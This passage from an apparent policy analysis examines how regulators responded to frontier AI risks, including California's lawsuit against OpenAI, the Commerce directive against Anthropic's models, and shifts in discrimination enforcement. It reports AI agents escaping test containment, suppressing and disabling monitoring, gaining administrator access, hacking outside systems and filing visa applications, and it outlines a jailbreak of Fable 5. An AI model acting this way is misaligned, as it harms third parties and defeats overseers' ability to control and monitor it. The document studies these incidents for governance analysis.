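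Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who depends on a computer or an internet connection. This helps him show that the hazard affects the public as well as Hugging Face. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents similarly attacked code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases that hold health information.

OpenAI's lawyers will probably object that lead paint is a known poison in particular buildings, whereas California is worried about what future models might do in tests. Courts have generally been reluctant to stop a nuisance that hasn't begun unless harm is close to certain. They have also disagreed about how far nuisance law should extend. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it thought nuisance law was the wrong way to regulate a product.

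California's best answer is that this nuisance has already begun. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI also reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A judge who accepts those facts would face a repeated failure, which is much easier to forbid than a speculative harm.

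#### The missing records

A court can learn little from the figure of 80 without the details of each incident. Some agents may have only visited a website, while others may have come close to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Headwaters Wire reports that Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, and he alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply". According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), Bonta described the response as publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for some of the redactions, such as keeping useful details from hackers.

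Bonta can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce the records, and he has other ways to get them through the lawsuit. Until he has them, California's case is weaker, just as missing data has weakened Mobley's case against Workday.

The admission may also make other companies less candid, because OpenAI told the attorney general about more than 80 incidents and that number became a central allegation against it. A legal duty to report would reduce this problem.

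#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying and disclosing misalignment. It also says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. OpenAI calls LASST's lawsuit "completely without merit" but accepts that the attack was "a serious incident".

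The new safeguards could matter a great deal, since a judge has less reason to order changes that a company has already made. The argument that other laboratories have the same problem is weaker. It doesn't rebut the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own monitoring, and the public faces more danger if every laboratory has the problem. But it is a good reason to prefer an industry-wide rule to an order against one company.

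OpenAI also has a reasonable defence for switching off the safeguards, because a test of a model's hacking ability would understate the danger if the model refused to hack. Regulators want developers to run such tests. The case against OpenAI is therefore strongest on containment and monitoring. A badly written order could discourage useful testing.

### How large could the penalties be?

The complaint asks for $2,500 per violation against each defendant. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as one violation. All the counts below are hypothetical:

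| One violation for each... | Count | Total for one defendant | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Action during the attack | 17,000 | $42.5 million | $85 million |
| Californian who saw a misleading safety claim | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

Florida's complaint puts OpenAI's valuation at more than $850 billion. Even a $42.5 million penalty for 17,000 violations would be about 0.005 percent of that. The company could easily afford it, so the judgment-proof problem doesn't arise. But the penalty has no connection to the size of the danger. An escape that could have shut down a hospital might count as one violation, the same as an escape that loaded a harmless web page.

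Counting misleading statements could produce a much larger penalty. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted individual communications. But California would have to prove how many misleading statements reached people, and the judge could set a lower amount for each.

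California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices. It will be hard to calculate how much a company earned from a poorly contained test, particularly if it hadn't yet sold the model it was testing.

### What an order could say

An injunction or abatement order could do more than monetary remedies to prevent another attack, if it avoided the vagueness that led the Eleventh Circuit to vacate the FTC's order against LabMD. That ruling doesn't bind a California court, but state judges also need orders they can enforce.

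After the Hugging Face attack, a judge could write a more specific order. It could, for example, forbid OpenAI from using any system with a route to the internet to test a model's hacking ability without safeguards. It could also require OpenAI to stop a test as soon as an agent escapes, keep it stopped until an outside expert has checked the repair, and report every escape to the attorney general within 72 hours. The judge could tell whether OpenAI had obeyed each instruction.

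Monitoring would be harder to specify. According to Johnson, evaluators have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. An order to install such a monitor would be easy to enforce but would do little good if the agents could disable the monitor. A judge might have to choose between a precise requirement that could become outdated within months and a vague one that nobody could enforce.

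### From one attack to the larger risk

General law covered much of the risk. Attorneys general could demand records, challenge OpenAI's statements about its testing, and ask judges to restrict future tests. They did this although no statute made any of them responsible for catastrophic AI risk, and the victim didn't have to sue. Harm-based regulators can therefore act on a precursor incident, and the claim that they must wait for a catastrophe is too strong. However, California has yet to show that it can win.

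Enforcers are less able to act when the only victim is the developer. California alleges that a swarm of agents also compromised OpenAI's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. That may be a more worrying sign of lost control than the attack on Hugging Face, but it gave no outsider a reason to complain. California can include it in the lawsuit mainly because agents attacked other organisations too. Enforcers would have even less basis to act if a model concealed its abilities but never left the laboratory.

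Eighty losses of control without a catastrophe are also weak evidence of safety, as is a decade without a disaster. If each incident had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through all 80 without one would still be about 45 percent. The true risk could be far lower, or it could be higher if later models are more capable. A penalty for past incidents doesn't oblige anyone to measure that risk.

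Enforcement was also slow for a technology that changes every few months. Nearly six months passed between the agents' alleged first access to the internet and California's lawsuit. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 25 September to 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire. Under a licensing system, an authority could have decided when it was safe to resume.

Another lawsuit tests whether general law can address the danger without relying on a particular attack. On 12 November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, but much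 of its introduction consists of the companies' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at roughly 25 percent. It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

These warnings make it difficult for the companies to call the danger unforeseeable. The warnings are weaker evidence of how likely the danger is, because an executive's estimate is a personal judgment and "really, really badly" could mean many things. Like LASST, the groups must also show that they have lost money or property. If they win, the court would have to decide what evidence of safety would let development resume. Bonta is asking for less, because a judge can order OpenAI to contain its tests without deciding whether anyone should build the next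 model.

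## Which authorities restricted AI before anyone was hurt?

The US Commerce Department in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, although nobody had reported an injury from either. It relied on export-control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign adversaries. California sued OpenAI five months later, but that was after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

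### A voluntary order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found security flaws in every operating system and browser it examined. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) reports that the company gave it to about 20 organisations at first and later to 150, including banks and software and communications companies. Officials didn't have to prove anything to get this restriction, but they couldn't count on the next developer to restrict its model.

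President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, tried to make early cooperation routine. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a process with three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides, partly from classified tests of hacking ability, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
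2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who will get it early.

A developer can refuse all of this. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order contains no penalty for staying out, although a company that does may find it harder to win government contracts. The order's threshold also concerns only hacking, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not meet it.

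Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence for new AI models. This only stops an agency from citing section 3 as its authority for a licence, though officials have since described it as a bar on licensing. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and Commerce used one of them ten days later.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States and even if that person worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties,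 according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted.

The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited. One is a regulation about military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela. The other lets agencies place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

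Commerce had much less to prove than the FTC would have in an unfairness case, which requires actual or likely injury. Under the regulation Lutnick cited, Commerce needs to find only an "unacceptable risk" that the technology will reach a foreign military-intelligence user. The department made that decision itself, without a hearing or public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

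The export-control statute also exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the court review that other agencies face, although a company can still argue in court that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

### How strong was the evidence?

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it.

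The government and Anthropic described this very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

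Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work, several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack.

These results matter because withdrawing Fable would prevent little harm if an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. But they don't show that the government was wrong to worry. A jailbreak that exposes something minor may mean the safeguards are weaker than the developer thinks, and the next one might expose abilities that no other model has. Anthropic's best reply is that internal and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

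Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with an evaluation that justified shutting the model down. Without seeing the evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether Commerce had better evidence or acted on a weak report.

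### How Anthropic got its models back

Under the directive, Anthropic had to satisfy Commerce, which didn't have to justify the restriction to anyone. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. But the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research.

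On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again and lifted the restriction on Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The directive's great advantage was speed. The whole restriction lasted 18 days, whereas the FTC took months just to finalise its settlement with Cox. The directive was also reversible, so if it was a mistake, customers lost less than three weeks' access. That was still a real loss, since Anthropic said it had deployed the product to hundreds of millions of people. Rozenshtein adds that a control on foreign employees could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

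Forrest notes that Commerce's intervention three days after the release worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. If a developer had published the weights for anyone to download, Commerce could not have recalled them with a letter.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model in advance. The offices cited no law that required OpenAI to agree.

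OpenAI agreed anyway, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending computer networks.

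CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had received the government's approval. A White House official denied this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

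### Is this licensing by another name?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, even though no single step did. On this view, OpenAI accepted a "voluntary" request because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

Kessler's testimony is good evidence for that reading. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the process in the June order. A company that hears this from the official who runs export controls has good reason to ask the government before releasing a model.

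However, the arrangement lacks much of what makes a licence tolerable to companies. A drug company knows how to apply to the FDA, what evidence the agency wants, and roughly how long the review will take. In June no AI developer knew what would satisfy the government or when it would decide, so officials had something closer to an unpredictable veto.

#### Secrecy

The threshold in the June order is classified, and the directive to Anthropic was a private letter. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but had not published it by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (2026) by Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Commerce whether other models had the same ability, whether it had tested them all against one standard,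 and what Anthropic had to do to end the restriction.

Some secrecy is reasonable. Attackers could learn what to try from a published hacking test, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But the government could keep the test questions secret while publishing the deadlines, the list of officials who decide, and a way to appeal.

#### Weak legal authority

Export-control law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The dispute is over whether using a model counts as a release. A Fable user types a request and gets an answer but never sees the weights or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover.

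Commerce could answer that access gives away the technology indirectly, because a foreign company can use a model's answers to train its own. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument weak. The rules already exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from this definition of an export, even though an expert can, with much work, use it to reconstruct the version the programmer wrote.

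Rozenshtein considers another argument, that some answers are themselves controlled technology if they help someone build tools for a cyberattack. That would support blocking those answers, but it would justify cutting off all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block them, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible but uncertain, and notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Its members evidently thought existing law might not cover it.

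Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide.

#### Selective use

Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and was fighting the company in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use the same power to favour a company his family had invested in.

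The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the claim that the government acted only out of a grudge, since OpenAI had no such quarrel with it. But the government made a polite request to OpenAI, while it threatened the other company with prosecution. This may be partly because Fable was already on sale. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

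#### The government's case

The government's main defence is speed. If a model on sale can help foreign spies break into American computers, a rule that takes a year to write will come too late, while a private letter can take effect the same day. Kessler also rejected the idea that more regulation "equates to more national security". Officials can add that they lifted the controls once Anthropic had improved its safeguards, and that under the June order they ask for cooperation first.

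This is a strong argument for an emergency power, but it doesn't justify keeping the criteria secret after the emergency ended. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and transparent process. So the disagreement is mostly about who should write the rules and whether a company can challenge a decision.

### Other preventive measures

Several other measures also operate without waiting for a serious injury. Most demand information, and few can stop a model.

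| Measure | Trigger | Evidence needed | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | A model passes a classified threshold of hacking ability | Government tests, if the developer agrees | None |
| Export-control directive (June 2026) | Commerce finds an unacceptable risk | The department's own assessment, which it did not publish | A licence requirement, with criminal and civil penalties for ignoring it |
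| GPT-5.6 preview (June 2026) | A White House request | No published standard; CAISI ran tests | None stated |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023–2025) | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations, or fewer for some biological models | The company's reports on training, security and safety tests | Fines or prison for refusing to report, but no power to block a model |
| Federal reporting demand (October 2026) | Any incident involving a company's model | The company's own disclosure | None stated |
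| EU AI Act | Training with more than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | The developer's tests and risk assessments, which the Commission can check | Fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Developers' own frameworks | The company's tests find a dangerous ability | The company's judgment that its safeguards are good enough | None, unless a law makes the company keep its promises |

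#### Reporting to the US government

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers of the largest models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. The department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports in September 2024, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government could have learned that a model was dangerous, but it would have needed another law to stop the release.

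The October 2026 demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force. Anthropic had told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Officials processed none of them. Another incident involved a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The task force responded by announcing that companies must report incidents immediately and repair any harm, which it called "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) note in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the task force did not explain what would happen to a company that refused.

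Unlike most of California's SB 53, the demand covers events that caused no injury. But it has no legal basis and carries no penalty, so it depends on companies' fear of what officials might do next. Being candid can also hurt a company, as OpenAI's admission to California's attorney general showed. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. That should produce more reports, though it may also weaken the cases that harm-based enforcers could build from them.

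#### Developers' own frameworks

The leading developers have published policies on which abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. According to OpenAI's page on GPT-5.6, the model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't turn them into a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI concluded that it fell below the "Critical" level for hacking. By September the company had released Astra, the first of its models to reach its highest threshold for cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). OpenAI itself decided whether its safeguards were sufficient for the release.

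Companies can also rewrite these policies. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the policy. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a much more conditional one, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little if its competitors carried on. SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but it lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

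#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act grants the clearest preventive powers. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

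If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also restrict a model or order its recall where necessary. It can act before anyone is injured, but unlike Lutnick it has to work from a published law. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes this requirement as the central difference from the June order, under which nobody outside government can see the criteria for access.

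The Commission has yet to show how it will use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the act doesn't apply because it exempts research.

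That exemption covers research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that agents attacking other people's computers were operating in the real world. The companies could reply that the act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and that nobody intended the agents to leave the laboratory. If the companies are right, the EU's preventive rules would apply only once a model goes on the market, though it can do serious damage before then.

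## Does enforcement structure explain who acted better than a missing mandate?

The European Commission has an explicit duty to control large-scale risks from AI models. The US Commerce Department has no such duty, yet it forced two models off the market before the Commission had restricted any. Enforcement structure therefore seems to explain who acts better than mandates do. But much of the record also fits a political explanation, that authorities act when their leaders want them to.

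### What each explanation predicts

- If missing mandates cause inaction, authorities whose statutes name catastrophic AI risk should act on it, and other authorities should mostly leave it alone.
- If structure causes inaction, an authority that must wait for harm should stay idle even when its statute names catastrophe. Officials should also use preventive powers against AI that legislators created for something else.
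- If politics causes inaction, the same authority should change course when its leaders change, even though its statute stays the same.

More than one of these can be true at once. Five cases help to separate them:

| Authority | Does its mandate name catastrophic AI risk? | Can it act before harm? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | No | Only if it shows deception or likely injury | Demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 |
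| California, under SB 53 | Yes | Partly, since most reportable incidents require injury but the duty to follow safety frameworks does not | Sued OpenAI under two general laws |
| Commerce Department | No | Yes, if it finds an unacceptable risk | Imposed a licence requirement that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, but only since August 2026 | Reportedly plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic |
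| Leading developers | No | Yes, because they control their models | Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 |

The FTC and the Commerce Department are the most useful pair to compare because neither has a statute that mentions catastrophic AI risk, and the same president chose both heads. A large remaining difference is what they have to prove. Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, when nobody had reported an injury. The FTC isn't known to have acted on AI models' hacking abilities until after AI agents broke into Hugging Face. This supports the structural explanation, although Commerce also has its own AI testing centre.

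California added a mandate but mostly kept the harm trigger. SB 53 names catastrophic risk, yet after the attack on Hugging Face the state's attorney general relied on general laws instead. If mandates were decisive, we would expect the attorney general to have used SB 53 more. However, the statute had been in force for only about six months, and California may still enforce its requirement that developers follow their published frameworks.

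The Commission has both a mandate and preventive powers, so both explanations predict that it would act. But when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Commission was in a weak position because it couldn't enforce developers' duties for another four months. PPC Land (2026) cites people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share the model. They also said that Washington generally opposed sharing it with other governments. The Commission confirmed an agreement on access on 1 June, after several meetings. A regulator abroad may therefore depend on the developer's home government, whatever powers its own statute gives it.

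Developers can prevent harm without a mandate, since they need nobody's permission to withhold a product, but having that power doesn't give them sufficient reason to use it. OpenAI had the same control over its hacking tests in July, and it allegedly resumed them two days after taking a compromised part of the test environment offline.

### Discrimination law after the change of president

Discrimination law provides the clearest evidence that politics influenced enforcement, because the statutes stayed the same when the president changed. Within weeks of President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the EEOC removed three documents about workplace technology from its website, according to Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025). One had advised employers to check AI hiring tools for worse outcomes among protected groups. Another explained how such tools could illegally screen out people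 with disabilities. The agency's formal enforcement plan still listed employers' use of AI as a priority, because the EEOC needed a quorum of commissioners to change it.

In April 2025 the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* told all agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of any law to the extent that it included disparate-impact liability. It cited the section of Title VII that contains the standard. It also gave the EEOC, the CFPB, the FTC and other agencies 45 days to review pending cases that relied on that standard.

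That September, EEOC managers gave staff until the end of the month to close almost every pending charge that rested only on disparate impact. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reports that the workers who filed them would get letters allowing them to sue within 90 days. The right to sue is a poor substitute for an investigation if software rejected them, because a single applicant can't see how the software treated everyone else.

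Leah Cross, an Amazon driver, sued the EEOC for closing her case. She argued that federal law requires the agency to investigate charges like hers, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In November 2025 a federal judge dismissed her suit for lack of standing. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Wins Dismissal of Amazon Worker's Disparate Impact Lawsuit* (2025) quotes the finding that she had not "suffered a cognizable injury", meaning one a court can recognise.

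The detailed legal justification came later. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the agency applied them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, answered on 9 June that they were not. The Justice Department says that under this opinion an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. A worker must prove that a specific practice caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative that would reduce the disparity.

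National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state claims. But the EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The four-fifths rule comes from those guidelines.

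The CFPB similarly withdrew dozens of guidance documents on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. One covered what lenders must tell people denied credit by a complex algorithm, and another covered algorithmic scores in hiring.

In April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule declaring that the federal law against credit discrimination doesn't cover disparate impact. The regulation had contained an "effects test" since 1977, and the bureau had supported it under the previous three administrations, including Trump's first, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) explains. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, and Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that most opposed the change. By the time the rule took effect in July, the bureau had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in its enforcement,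 according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

Officials would answer that they were correcting a legal error. The CFPB has a reasonable argument, because the credit statute doesn't expressly mention disparate impact. The EEOC's position is harder to explain this way. Congress wrote the standard into Title VII in 1991, and the agency closed its cases nine months before the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion. No court had struck the provision down in the meantime. A change of leadership is the simplest explanation for the timing.

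An agency can therefore have a clear mandate, a workable trigger and an accepted method of proof, and still stop enforcing the law. Courts rarely intervene, because the Supreme Court held in 1985 that they generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce.

Licensing would make this kind of retreat harder. Companies can carry on when a harm-based enforcer does nothing, but a product that needs a licence normally stays off the market until the authority acts. Leaders who want looser control would therefore have to approve applications or change the rules. They could still approve everything, but they would leave a record of decisions that opponents could criticise and perhaps challenge in court.

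### The White House's change of course

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's reporting order for AI developers. His administration called the requirements "unnecessarily burdensome". The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which hadn't changed. Trump had the same power Biden had used and chose not to use it, as the political explanation predicts.

The same president then signed the June 2026 order on reviewing advanced models. A month earlier, his administration had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to assess their models before release. Mythos Preview is the more likely cause of this second turn, which a change of leaders can't explain. PPC Land cites experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who say that concern about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws directly accelerated the order.

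The new order is voluntary and leaves out Biden's provisions on civil rights and algorithmic discrimination, so PPC Land goes too far in calling the reversal "a full circle". The administration became more active on hacking while it was still withdrawing from discrimination cases. New evidence of danger probably explains why it returned to advanced models, and its political priorities help explain which kinds of harm it took up.

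Enforcement structure can explain why Commerce was able to act within days once officials had decided to do something, but not why it acted when it did. Commerce already had the power to send private export-control letters in 2025, and didn't use it to restrict an AI model until June 2026.

### The FTC's proposal on "steering"

The FTC's harm trigger also restrains its leaders less than the structural explanation suggests. In December 2025 Trump ordered the agency to explain how federal law affects state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that the order gave it 90 days. On 1 July 2026, more than three months late, the agency proposed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its argument has four steps:

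1. Companies market AI systems as helpful and effective, so people expect the most accurate answers those systems can give.
2. If a company secretly steers a system towards some other aim, it misleads them.
3. The company can't excuse this by saying that it was trying to obey a state law.
4. Federal law therefore overrides a state law to the extent that it requires such deception.

*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that ordinary mistakes wouldn't count as deception, but misleading people about how often they happen might. A company could protect itself by clearly disclosing its aims.

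The main target is Colorado. In May its legislators dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, after negotiations under pressure from the December order and a federal lawsuit. The FTC still objected to the narrower law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The FTC said in its announcement that the law appears to "coerce" companies into changing their models' output to advance the state's ideological objectives. Both commissioners voted to seek comments until 31 July, and they appear not to have issued a final version.

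Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the FTC's proposal doesn't identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer. In December 2025, under the same chairman, the FTC had set aside its order against Rytr because the complaint hadn't shown that injury was likely. Seven months later, it proposed a theory that could affect the whole AI industry without giving an example of an injured customer.

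The Rytr case and the new proposal aren't fully comparable. The Rytr case relied partly on unfairness, while the proposal relies on deception, which doesn't require proof of injury. The proposal is also only a statement of how the FTC reads the law. To punish anyone, the agency would need an actual company that had made a misleading claim, and it would probably have to answer Techdirt's argument that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what a model outputs. The FTC's leaders announced an ambitious theory despite the limits on the agency's powers, which would still apply in court.

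The FTC could apply similar reasoning to catastrophic risk. For example, it might declare that a developer deceives customers if it advertises a model as safe without disclosing that the model escaped during tests. That statement would fit the agency's mandate at least as well as the one on steering. The FTC hasn't issued one, which suggests that its priorities, as well as the need to prove harm, have limited what it does about catastrophe.

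### Expertise, lobbying and visible incidents

Expertise also influences who acts. The June order gives the Treasury a leading role in coordinating the repair of software flaws, although other agencies specialise in cybersecurity. According to PPC Land, Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests the Treasury may have been chosen because it kept its cybersecurity staff through recent federal workforce cuts. If so, it received the mandate partly because it had the staff to carry it out.

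Critics can also question whether an agency understands a technology well enough to regulate it. In its comment on the steering proposal, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) told the FTC that any such policy must be based on an accurate and comprehensive understanding of how AI models work.

Lobbying may explain why the rules are structured as they are. A draft of the June order would have given the government 90 days to examine a model. Trump postponed signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and the final version allows up to 30 days. In California, Anthropic and others had earlier asked legislators to narrow the attorney general's power under SB 1047 to seek penalties before anyone was hurt. Companies that dislike preventive regulation have good reason to push for rules that are enforced only after harm occurs, so a weak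 structure may result from their influence. These episodes show that companies can change a draft, but they don't show how often lobbying stops an authority from using powers it already has.

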